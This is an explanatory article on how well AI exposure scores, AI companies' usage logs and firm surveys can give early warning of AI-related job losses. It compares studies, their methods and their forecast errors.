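Economists use exposure scores to estimate whether exposed places or occupations have lost jobs, and the result can depend on which AI model assigned the scores. Yin and colleagues ran the same difference-in-differences analysis with each model's scores. For individual workers, the estimated effect varied in size by a factor of 2.4. For counties, it ranged from a statistically significant negative effect to a positive one that was not significant. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin recommends that researchers publish the range of estimates instead of a single number, and that governments not set retraining priorities based on one model's ratings.

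Some results hold across raters. Henseke and colleagues found that the pay gap between more and less exposed British occupations narrowed by about 2% after 2022, comparing an occupation a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking with one three quarters of the way up. The gap narrowed with all nine raters' scores, although the narrowing began before ChatGPT. But their estimates for job adverts changed sign depending on the rater once they allowed for remote work. Repeating an analysis with several raters takes little effort, and a warning based on a single set of scores deserves little trust until somebody has done so.

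### Why scores go out of date

Many studies still build on the exposure scores from 2023, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Those scores describe what a model of early 2023 could do. The best models now score about 26% higher than GPT-4 did on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models, but nobody can convert that gain into a number of extra tasks.

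A score can become outdated even if the job stays the same. Suppose a software company starts selling a tool that lets AI update the hospital's patient records. That task's rating should rise from 0.5 to 1, and the clerk's score from 0.65 to 0.80, but the published score stays at 0.65 unless somebody rates the task again. A score can also become outdated when the clerk takes on tasks that O*NET doesn't yet list.

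Rating every task again with a newer model changes the rater as well as the technology being rated, which makes the results harder to compare. Mouchel and colleagues told seven models to assume a 2026 assistant that can browse the web and work in office programs. Six of the seven rated more tasks as directly exposed than the 13.5% in the 2023 ratings, as one would expect after three years of progress. But they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the class that needs added software or images, against 41% in 2023, and the average score fell. Someone comparing the two sets of ratings might conclude that AI had become less capable. Mouchel and colleagues plan to publish dated releases from a single procedure, so that users can compare them task by task.

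Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, get round the problem by having the same model rate every task at several stages of AI's development. They describe the capabilities of each stage to the model and ask what percentage of the task AI could do. Their first version had five stages:

| Stage | Capability | Start | Average score, rated by GPT-4o | Average score, rated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
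|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine learning before ChatGPT | Before November 2022 | 25 | 31 |
| 2 | Early chatbots | December 2022 | 33 | 42 |
| 3 | Models that handle images as well as text | October 2023 | 48 | 56 |
| 4 | Models that reason step by step | December 2024 | 64 | 71 |
| 5 | Agents that carry out whole workflows | None given in 2025 | 81 | 84 |

The scores are out of 100, and a fixed score can quickly become obsolete. Customer service representatives went from around 50 at the second stage to above 80 at the fourth, two years later. With Claude as the rater, all 513 occupations score at least 55 at the fifth stage, so a cut-off of 50 no longer distinguishes between them. The fifth-stage scores were a forecast, since widely available agents didn't yet exist when the models produced them. A later version of the paper, with data to mid-2026, uses four stages and treats the agent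 era as having begun.

Another approach tests which work AI can complete instead of relying on ratings. The Remote Labor Index, which Lund and colleagues review, measures the share of real remote-work projects that AI agents complete to an acceptable standard. The best agents completed 2.5% in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. This kind of measure has an advantage for early warning because anyone can rerun the same projects on each new model and date the change. The index covers only work that people can do remotely and deliver as a finished product, which excludes most of a hospital clerk's daily work.

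### Predictive tests

To be useful as a warning, exposure scores should at least predict who uses AI, and they do so moderately well. In pairs of British workers where one reported using AI at work in 2023–24 and the other didn't, Henseke and colleagues' index ranks the user higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Predicting job loss is harder. Frank and colleagues tested a dozen or so scores against unemployment risk, which they defined as

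unemployment risk = *U* / (*U* + *N*)

where *U* is the number of people from an occupation group who are drawing unemployment benefit in a given state and month, and *N* is the number employed in it. The best single score explained 10.7% of the variation in this risk, and Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%. All the scores combined explained 29.8%. Education, skills, state and season alone accounted for 57.4%, and adding the scores raised that to 75.5%.

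The 18-point improvement is large, but it isn't evidence about generative AI. The data run from 2010 to 2020, and several of the scores came out during or after that decade, so the exercise shows that the scores fit the past. The researchers tested the combined model on held-out observations, but these came from the same years. In the full model, the score for exposure to language models has a small negative coefficient, meaning that exposed occupations had slightly lower unemployment risk. This is unsurprising, since almost nobody used such models in that decade, and it is a reason not to apply the combined formula to 2026.

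Dominski and Lee's study is the better test because it uses outcomes from after ChatGPT's release. They linked their scores to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the official unemployment rate. The first version, from July 2025, compared the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. In occupations whose exposure had risen more, employment had fallen, unemployment was higher and hours were shorter. According to Lund and colleagues, a 10-point larger rise in exposure went with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points.

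With data to the middle of 2026 and a revised method, the general decline was no longer detectable. Total employment in an occupation fell by about 1.9% for each standard deviation of extra exposure (roughly the gap between a typical occupation and the average one), but the standard error was 1.45, so the true figure could easily be zero. The overall unemployment rate hadn't detectably changed either. A government that had acted on the first version would have prepared for a broad loss of jobs that didn't appear in a further year of data. Dominski and Lee had warned in 2025 that the survey has few respondents in each occupation and that their margins of error might be too narrow.

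The decline among young workers did hold up. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% per standard deviation of exposure between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT shows a fall of 0.7%, well within the margin of error, so the decline doesn't appear to continue a trend that began before ChatGPT.

Dominski and Lee's raters worked in 2026 and could have known which jobs were shrinking. To check that this hadn't driven the result, they repeated the analysis with two sets of scores that predate the decline. GPT-4 produced one set, Eloundou's, in March 2023, and Edward Felten and colleagues published the other that year. The estimated falls were 10.3 and 9.2 log points (close to percentages at this size), similar to the estimate from the new scores. This is the best evidence that an exposure index can identify the affected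 group in advance. It also suggests that as an index ages, its scores become less accurate, but its ranking of jobs holds up better.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the decline among young workers. Rai argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that Eloundou's scores and an earlier index by Felten mostly measure how much mental work a job involves. If so, anything that hurts office work in general would look like an effect of AI. For instance, offices where people work from home may be less willing to hire beginners because training them is harder at a distance. Controlling for the change in remote work reduced Dominski and Lee's estimate of the fall among young workers from 8.2 to 7.6 log points. Also controlling for the level of remote work cut the estimate by a third to a half, and in one version it was no longer statistically significant. Part of the decline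 may therefore have nothing to do with AI, but the survey isn't enough to determine how much.

The scores were also a poor guide to which exposed workers would be affected. Losses among young people were mainly in office and administrative support, especially customer service. Technical occupations, where AI's capabilities advanced most, contributed little, with computing and mathematical jobs accounting for 2% of the estimated fall.

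### Why a score has no date

An official who read Eloundou's scores in the spring of 2023 would have had a list of occupations covering about 36 million American workers. On Dominski and Lee's evidence, the list would have been a reasonable guide to where jobs for young people would decline. They estimate a fall of 3% to 5% over three-year periods ending in 2025, and of 8% over those ending in the first half of 2026. The official couldn't have predicted this timing from the scores, which are calculated only from ratings and weights that contain no dates and would have fitted a fall in 2024 or 2035 equally well.

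Researchers update some indices at each stage of AI, but the dates in these indices are the release dates of new models. The indices leave out budgets, privacy rules and staff turnover, which affect how long a hospital takes to buy records software, connect it and decide not to replace a clerk. Detecting and publishing the signal takes little time, because researchers can rate every occupation within weeks of a new model's release. But nobody knows how long after the signal job losses occur, so the lead time can't be calculated.

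Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls exposure scores conjecture rather than measurement and warns policymakers that the scores can't isolate AI's role in the labour market. The scores can still help a government decide which occupations to measure more closely. Dominski and Lee had about 515 responses per occupation from the household survey over six months, many from the same people in successive months, which is too few to detect a modest change in one occupation. A statistics agency could average the scores from several raters and use the resulting ranking to choose about fifty occupations in which to interview more people.

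## Usage logs published by AI companies

AI companies keep records of what customers ask their systems to do, and a few publish statistics from them. Unlike exposure scores, these records are dated and can show when AI use in an occupation surges. People usually start using AI for a task before an employer cuts jobs over it, so a surge could give notice of job losses in that occupation.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most detailed usage statistics in its Anthropic Economic Index, which it started in February 2025. The company says it is building an early-warning system for a slump in white-collar jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector*.

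### From conversations to statistics

The method behind the index, set out in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), turns private conversations into public figures in four steps:

1. Anthropic draws a sample of conversations. Until March 2026 each release used about a week's worth, and since June 2026 the company has sampled some every day.
2. Clio, a privacy tool that Anthropic built, has Claude answer set questions about each conversation, such as whether it was for work. Researchers see totals for groups of conversations.
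3. Claude picks the O*NET task that best fits the conversation. A request to reword a letter to a patient might go under a clerk's correspondence.
4. Claude also labels how the person worked with it, and Anthropic adds up the labels by task and occupation.

Claude classifies each request without information about the user's job, so a manager's request for help with a spreadsheet formula may count as computer work. In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic (2026) published in June, 23% of respondents were managers, but only 4% of sessions matched management tasks.

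The matching also favours tasks with general descriptions. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares chat logs with *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which measured AI use by task and occupation from a survey of workers. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to the task "editing written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include it. The most-used 5% of tasks accounted for 57% of use in the chat data and 19% in the survey. If a model matches the hospital clerk's letters to an editor's task, editors look more exposed than they are and clerks less exposed.

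### Doing the task or helping with it

Anthropic sorts conversations into automation, in which Claude does the task with little input from the person, and augmentation, in which the two work together. Each has its own patterns:

| Type | Pattern | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | Hands over the whole task, such as translating a document |
| Automation | Feedback loop | Asks for a result, then for changes ("make it more casual") |
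| Augmentation | Task iteration | Refines a piece of work together with Claude |
| Augmentation | Learning | Asks for knowledge or an explanation |
| Augmentation | Validation | Has Claude check or improve finished work |

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart. For example, a conversation in which a clerk asks for two changes to a letter could be classified as either.

The split between automation and augmentation depends heavily on the product. In August 2025, about 77% of traffic through Claude's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, was automation and 12% was augmentation, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). On Claude.ai, the chat service, the split was nearly even. Automation dominated in 97% of the tasks that appeared in API traffic, compared with 47% on Claude.ai.

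The automation label describes a conversation and is weak evidence of what will happen to the job, even though automation sounds like the more worrying type. A clerk who hands all her letters to Claude may spend the freed hours on patient records, while three clerks may now be able to do the work of four at a hospital where Claude only helps with letters.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft studied about 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant from September 2024. They classified each conversation twice, once by the task the person was trying to do and once by the task the AI performed. If a clerk asks how to word an apology, she is writing a letter and the AI is giving advice. People most often wanted information, help with writing and help with communicating. The researchers also scored each occupation from 0 to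 1 for how applicable AI is to it. Sales jobs scored almost as high as computing jobs (0.29 against 0.30), whereas computing dominates Claude's logs.

OpenAI's main public data on ChatGPT use, from a 2025 paper by Chatterji and colleagues, is too coarse to show when a particular occupation is in trouble. Yin and Ogut note that it covers only broad groups of occupations. Work accounts for 57% of use among people in computing jobs and 40% among a large group that includes office, sales, service and manual workers, so office clerks and dishwashers get the same figure.

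### Observed exposure

The indicator that comes closest to a warning for particular occupations is observed exposure, which Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built from the Claude logs and the Eloundou ratings. In simplified form it is

observed exposure = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ × (*a*ᵢ + ½(1 − *a*ᵢ))

where *w*ᵢ is the share of working time that task *i* takes. The term *c*ᵢ is 1 if the 2023 ratings class the task as feasible for a language model and it turns up often enough in work-related Claude use, and 0 otherwise. The term *a*ᵢ is the share of that use that is automated. Fully automated use therefore counts in full and assistance counts half.

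The hospital clerk spends 50% of her time on letters, 30% on patient records and 20% on handing out files. If letters appear in the logs only as assistance, they count at half weight and contribute 0.5 × ½ = 0.25. AI could update patient records with added software, but this use is too rare in the logs to count, and AI cannot hand out files. Her score is therefore 0.25, compared with 0.65 on the Eloundou scale.

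Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude usage covers 33%. Coverage is highest for computer programmers, at 75%, and is 67% for data entry keyers. About 30% of workers have no coverage, including cooks, lifeguards and dishwashers, because their tasks rarely appear in the data.

Massenkoff and McCrory use the authorising of drug refills to show why use lags behind capability. The 2023 ratings class it as a task that AI could speed up on its own, and the economists agree, but they have never seen Claude do it. The law, missing software or the need for a human check can each delay the use of AI for a task by years.

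Several inputs are judgments about how much use is enough, how much to discount assistance, and how to treat tasks with nearly identical descriptions. Massenkoff and McCrory report that occupations keep almost the same ranking under many different choices. The time weights, which Claude estimated, are less settled. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) found that a separate set of estimates explained only about 24% of the variation in time shares that Anthropic had earlier obtained from a language model.

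The feasibility test is a more serious problem for a warning system. Observed exposure relies on the 2023 ratings, so it ignores any use of Claude for tasks that GPT-4's generation of models could not speed up. Such tasks made up only 3% of Claude use in the data for the March 2026 paper, but the effect of new abilities would show there first. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) adds that a score built partly on theoretical ratings can't be independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

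### The link to official projections

To check the measure, Massenkoff and McCrory compared it with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10 points of coverage. The Eloundou ratings alone had no such link, which is the best argument for adding usage data.

The link between coverage and forecast job growth is weak, as the economists acknowledge. An occupation at 75% coverage would grow 4.5 percentage points less over the decade than one at zero, or less than half a point a year. Past BLS forecasts were also only slightly more accurate than extending the previous decade's trend. Programming jobs were disappearing long before generative AI, so a score that ranks programmers highest will match a pessimistic forecast for them whether or not AI is the reason for it.

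The result also depends on whose conversations are used to calculate the score. Yin and Ogut repeated the comparison with other measures of AI use. Each figure is the difference in projected ten-year growth associated with one standard deviation more exposure.

| Measure of AI use | Difference in projected growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Observed exposure, as published | −0.70 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted to match the US workforce | −0.38 |
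| Microsoft's Copilot score | −1.50 |
| Workers' own reports of using AI at work | +1.67 |

The last row counts against treating AI use as a warning sign, because in the survey, occupations where more people use AI at work have better official job prospects.

### Claude's customers and the workforce

Yin and Ogut attribute much of this disagreement to differences in who uses each product. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of US employment, but tasks from those jobs account for 32% of conversations on Claude.ai and 52% of API traffic. Food preparation and serving jobs make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of Claude.ai conversations. A larger sample would not correct this, because it would still cover only Claude's customers.

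Their correction divides each occupation's score by its over-representation in the logs:

corrected score = score ÷ (share of conversations / share of employment)

Computing work is over-represented on Claude.ai by a factor of about 9.5 (32.3/3.4), so correcting for this greatly lowers its exposure scores. In the published ranking, statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries are among the most exposed. After the correction, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers rank highest. In a simulation of a $10 billion retraining fund, the choice of ranking changed where 39% of the money went.

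The correction probably goes too far, because dividing by the share of conversations removes real differences in AI use along with the distortion. Programmers do use AI more than waiters do. In a national survey from December 2024, 48% of workers in computing jobs had used generative AI at work in the past month, against 12% in personal services, and the computing workers who used it probably did so more often. Yin and Ogut treat the published and corrected estimates as the two ends of a range, which seems right.

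A warning system also needs to cover the people least visible in usage logs. A cashier whose employer installs an automated ordering system may never use a chatbot. If that system runs on another company's model, Anthropic's figures won't include it. Anthropic's API data covers only traffic that customers send to it directly. Workers who lose their jobs to AI also stop asking it for help with that work, so those conversations disappear from the logs just as the job losses occur.

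### Comparing the releases

Massenkoff and McCrory hope to track the gap between what AI could do and what people use it for, and to learn about economic changes as the gap narrows. Their paper measures the gap only once, using data from August and November 2025, so it can't show a trend. The six releases of the index from February 2025 to June 2026 are a better test of whether usage logs can show one.

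| Published | Conversations from | Time since last release | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 | – | Tasks and types of use |
| March 2025 | February 2025 | 6 weeks | Finer groups of requests |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 25 weeks | API traffic, figures by place |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 17 weeks | Task difficulty, autonomy, success |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | 10 weeks | How users improve with experience |
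| June 2026 | Spring 2026 | About 3 months | Daily sampling, outputs, a survey |

The release dates come from Anthropic's public data page (Anthropic, 2025), and the months the data cover come from Yin and Ogut. A surge of use that began in March 2025 would have become public in mid-September, six months later. If job losses followed the surge by twelve months, people outside the company would have had only six months' notice. Daily sampling could cut the delay to weeks if Anthropic also published more often.

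The releases show no steady move towards automation. Augmentation made up 57% of Claude.ai conversations in the first release and about half in August 2025. It was 52% in November and 53% the following February, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Automation in API traffic fell sharply over the same winter, which the site attributes to a change in how workflows were classified. Models became much more capable during these fourteen months, and companies began to sell agents that work for hours on their own.

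One possible reason is that people moved the automated work to other products. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and Cowork, an agent for office tasks, grew quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI, and began to report chat and Cowork together. The label depends heavily on the product. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single instruction.

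Such a move can hide a rise in automation from anyone who follows only one product. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 80 are in chat, 32 of them automated, and 20 are in an agent, 18 of them automated. A year later, the people who like to delegate have moved to the agent, so 50 sessions are in chat, 15 of them automated, and 50 are in the agent, 40 of them automated. The automated share has fallen from 40% to 30% in chat and from 90% to 80% in the agent, but it has risen from 50% to 55% overall.

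Individual occupations also move a lot in the rankings. Yin and Ogut found that 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking between the first and fifth releases, although the two rankings correlate at 0.85. They attribute much of the movement to changes in who uses Claude, since the largest shifts came with new products such as Claude Code.

A narrowing gap between observed exposure and the ceiling could therefore be a false alarm. Suppose the company that makes the hospital's records software switches from another supplier's model to Claude, and the software updates records without human help. Updating patient records now passes the usage test and counts in full, so the clerk's observed exposure jumps from 0.25 to 0.55, although nothing has changed at the hospital. The ceiling can also fall. When Mouchel and colleagues had newer models rate every task again, the average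 exposure score fell, so replacing the 2023 ratings could close part of the gap without any change in use.

Nobody knows what level of coverage puts jobs at risk. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which employment may not fall until AI has reached every task in a job. If that is right, the clerk's move from 0.25 to 0.55 means little for her as long as somebody still has to hand out the files. Other research they cite finds that demand for workers falls as average exposure rises, though by less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. If that is right, the clerk's move could affect demand for her work immediately.

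### Control of the data

Anthropic chooses what to sample, how to classify it and when to publish, and it sells the product whose use it measures. It could benefit from several different results, since heavy use is good advertising, a high share of augmentation is reassuring, and signs of job loss would support the prominent warnings of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. There is no sign that these interests have distorted the figures, and the company publishes its data under an open licence, which allowed Yin and Ogut to criticise the measure in detail. But outsiders who have only the totals can't check whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly.

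In August 2026 Anthropic described a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude use. Anthropic chose the partners, which the appendix to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) lists as a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A government that relied on the index would still depend on Anthropic to keep publishing it and to keep its definitions the same long enough to compare one year with the next.

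### When more use means more jobs

Heavy AI use in an occupation can accompany either job growth or job loss. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of software developers who become 50% more productive. A company that wants the same amount of software then needs only two thirds as many developers (1/1.5). If cheaper software leads the company to want twice as much, it needs a third more developers than before (2/1.5 ≈ 1.33). In both cases, the logs would show developers at the top of the ranking and coverage rising.

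Anthropic's June 2026 survey matched the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage, and those who handed over the most work were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a job. However, respondents had chosen to use Claude, and only 12% of them were women. They were more worried about others than about themselves, and over a third saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year. Finding out whether employers plan to hire fewer junior workers would require surveying employers.

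## Surveys of firms

Surveys of firms let researchers ask managers what they intend to do with the time that AI saves, which usage logs can't show. Researchers usually ask whether the firm uses AI, and whether AI has changed, or will change, the number of people the firm employs.

Asking firms about their staffing plans could give the earliest direct sign of what they intend to do. For example, the owner of a small accounting practice may decide in October not to replace a junior bookkeeper who is leaving in April. She could tell a surveyor in October, but job postings and payroll records won't reflect the decision until spring. Her answer is a useful warning only if she follows through.

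### The main surveys

The largest of these surveys is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and questions one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire every twelve weeks for a year. Only about 10% reply, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The Bureau asks about AI use in every round but has asked about AI's effect on employment only in two supplements, in the winters of 2023–24 and 2025–26.

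Two of the Federal Reserve's regional banks ask local firms about AI. Between May 12 and 20, 313 Texas executives answered the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), and the bank published the results on May 26. Two-thirds of their firms used AI, the same share as in December 2025. Two years earlier, the share was 40%, according to Dodini and Smith's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. The New York Fed surveys firms in New York and northern New Jersey every August. In *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), its economists report that 61% of service firms used AI, up from 40% in 2025 and 25% in 2024.

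Every quarter, Duke University and the Richmond and Atlanta Feds survey finance chiefs, who see the budgets for new staff. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, added AI questions in late 2025 and had 748 responses, including a supplementary sample. In the widest international survey, *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives the same questions across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They plan to repeat the survey twice a year.

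| Survey | AI's effect on staffing so far | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | 2.0% of firms cut jobs, 2.3% added them | No figure |
| Dallas Fed, May 2026, firms using AI | 10% need fewer workers, 1% need more | 29% will need fewer and 4% more "over the next few years" |
| New York Fed, August 2026, service firms using AI | 4% laid off staff, 15% hired fewer, 13% hired more | No figure |
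| Finance chiefs, late 2025 | No net effect in 2025 | 0.4% fewer jobs in 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | Over 90% report no effect in three years | 0.7% fewer jobs over three years |

The Census figures come from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), which shows much the same balance in the first supplement, when 2.8% of firms reported that AI had increased their employment and 2.6% that it had reduced it. These are probably percentages of the firms that use AI, because they add up to 5.4% and only about 5% of all firms used AI at the time. If so, AI had led about 0.4% of American employers to cut jobs by early 2026 (2% of the 18% that used it).

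About 117,000 businesses answered the second supplement, including about 21,000 that used AI. With a sample that size, the Bureau could probably detect a rise in the share of firms cutting jobs from 2% to 2.5%. But if it keeps to a two-year interval between supplements, the rise could go undetected for almost two years.

The Texas survey is quick but small. Only 203 firms answered the question on current staffing, so the estimate that 10% need fewer workers has a margin of error of about four points. In a new sample of the same size, the share would have to reach about 17% before the Dallas Fed could be confident it had risen.

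Surveys also give conflicting results on whether AI has reduced employment on balance. The Census figures show slightly more firms adding jobs than cutting them. In a worldwide survey by S&P Global, a financial data company, the share of firms reporting AI job losses over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains.

According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), firms that use AI in many business functions, or that invest in changing their operations around it, are more likely to report job cuts. After controlling for those two factors, workers' own use of AI for their tasks has no significant link to cuts. A rise in the number of firms that have rebuilt a department around AI would therefore be a better warning than a rise in the number that use it at all. Few firms have gone that far. In the New York Fed's 2026 survey, about 5% of service firms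 called AI a major strategic investment, and in the typical service firm that had adopted AI, 17% of workers used it.

### Turning answers into jobs

Yotzov and colleagues offered executives five answers, from a rise in employment of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%. They then gave each answer a number and averaged:

average effect = Σ (share of firms giving an answer) × (value of that answer)

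The average counts a small effect as a 2.5% change in employment and a large one as 7.5%. Over the next three years, 18% of firms expected a small cut and 8% expected a large one. Those expectations lower the average by 0.45 and 0.60 percentage points, respectively. Firms that expected to add jobs raise it to −0.7%, or about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries.

The value given to large cuts is a guess, since "more than 5%" covers both a firm that plans to cut 6% of its staff and one that plans to cut 40%. If the large cuts averaged 15%, the expected fall would be 1.3%, nearly twice as much. An early-warning system most needs to find the few firms planning very deep cuts, and this method would hide them.

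Weighting also changes the estimates. The finance chiefs in the sample of Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to reduce their own firms' employment by an average of 0.1% in 2026. When the researchers adjusted the sample to match the country's mix of firms and weighted each firm by its employment, the expected reduction rose to 0.4%. Large firms expected cuts, while small ones expected to add a few people. The weighted figure amounts to about 502,000 jobs, with a 95% confidence interval of 78,000 to 925,000.

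In their most specific forecast, the finance chiefs expected the share of their staff doing routine clerical work to fall by 0.8 percentage points in 2026 and by 2.2 points by 2028, with skilled technical jobs making up part of the difference. Such a shift would affect a hospital's clerks even if its total headcount stayed the same.

### Why adoption figures conflict

In late 2025 the Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. At almost the same time, the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which supplied the US responses for Yotzov and colleagues, put the figure at 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, gives several reasons for the difference.

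One difference between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures is how they weight firms. The Census figure counts each firm equally, while the Atlanta Fed's weights firms by number of employees. Suppose a town has nine shops with 10 workers each and a hospital with 910, and only the hospital uses AI. Then 10% of the town's employers use AI, but 91% of its workers have an employer that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but have 56% of the jobs, and they are the heaviest users of AI.

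Allen thinks that differences in the samples and heavier use at large firms probably account for a considerable part of the gap. But when the Census Bureau's researchers weighted their own results by employment, the rate rose only from 18% to 32%, which leaves 46 of the 60 points still to be explained.

Wording must account for some of the differences between surveys. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", a phrase meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). When it began asking about "any business function", the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 17%. The new question still covers only the previous two weeks. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of technologies, including text generation, image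 creation and robotics, and counts a firm that ticks any of them. The list probably reminds executives of uses they would otherwise forget. The owner of an accounting practice who uses a chatbot every few months to polish an advertisement might tick a box for the Atlanta Fed and truthfully answer no to the Census Bureau.

Surveys also differ in who answers them. The Atlanta Fed recruits senior executives by telephone and checks who they are. In late 2025, about one in ten Census respondents didn't know whether their business used AI. Senior executives know more about their firms' plans, but they may also feel pressure to report AI use. The Economic Innovation Group warns in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that some firms use AI without knowing it, because a supplier has built it into their software.

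| Measure | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Late 2025 | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Late 2025 | The same, in proportion to staff | 32% |
| Survey of workers, cited by Allen | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed, language models only | November 2025 | Firms, in proportion to staff | 54% |
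| Atlanta Fed, any AI | November 2025 | Firms, in proportion to staff | 78% |

The gap remained in September 2026. Among businesses whose transactions the corporate-card company Ramp tracks, 55.9% paid for an AI product that month, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The Census figure for the end of the month was 24.6%, as charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

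A warning depends on changes in AI use, so a survey that undercounts that use can still be useful if it undercounts by the same amount every time. On the new wording, the Census rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months. But that series can't be joined to the one before November 2025, and another break is possible. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that the Bureau is affected by a September 2026 executive order that directs federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". If the new term replaced the old one in the questionnaire, some respondents would probably change their answers even if their use of AI had not changed.

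### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares the share of businesses that told the Census Bureau they expected to use AI within six months with the share using it six months later. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then faster, and lately close to their forecasts. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed, a trade publication. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% did.

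*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that predictions of AI use were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, though the error varied greatly between industries. An error of 2 points matters more when 5% of firms use AI than when 20% do.

Firms' forecasts about staffing have been less accurate. Of these surveyors, only the New York Fed has published both firms' forecasts of AI-related staffing changes and what firms later reported. *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) gives firms' forecasts for the next six months, and the 2026 survey shows what firms reported a year later. The figures are for service firms that use AI or, for some of the forecasts, plan to use it.

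| Change because of AI | Expected, August 2024 | Reported, August 2025 | Expected, August 2025 | Reported, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | About 13% | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers | Not asked | 12% | Nearly 25% | 15% |
| Hired more workers | No figure | 11% | 10–15% | 13% |

Firms predicted extra hiring fairly accurately, but two years in a row they expected far more layoffs than they later reported. A government that treated the 13% as a warning would have raised a false alarm both times.

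The comparison is not exact. Each August, firms forecast the next six months and reported on the previous six, so the survey did not collect results for the months they had forecast. Some layoffs could have happened in those months, and some of the firms surveyed may have changed between years. The reported figures also vary in ways that AI can't easily explain. In August 2024, 10% of service firms using AI said it had led them to lay off workers in the previous six months. A year later, when many more firms used it, the figure was 1%.

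Executives forecast their own firms' total employment much better. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives' predictions of employment growth closely matched the growth their firms reported a year later. This is the best argument for taking their AI forecasts seriously, but those forecasts concern an unfamiliar technology over three years rather than ordinary growth over one. Even in ordinary times, hiring intentions did not improve Tan's forecasts of Australian unemployment.

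### Why stated plans mislead

An executive who says that AI will cut employment by 2% is comparing the firm's future with one in which AI doesn't exist. Nobody will observe that second future, so the forecast can't be checked even after three years. Yotzov and colleagues also put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, while American executives expected a 1.2% fall.

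Forecasts can also follow the general mood. British executives surveyed in early 2025 expected AI to cut their firms' employment by 0.8% over three years. By the following winter they expected 1.4%. The increase could be an early warning, since these executives' own use of AI had risen by about half in the meantime and they may have learned what it could do. It could equally reflect a year of headlines about AI and jobs, and the survey can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

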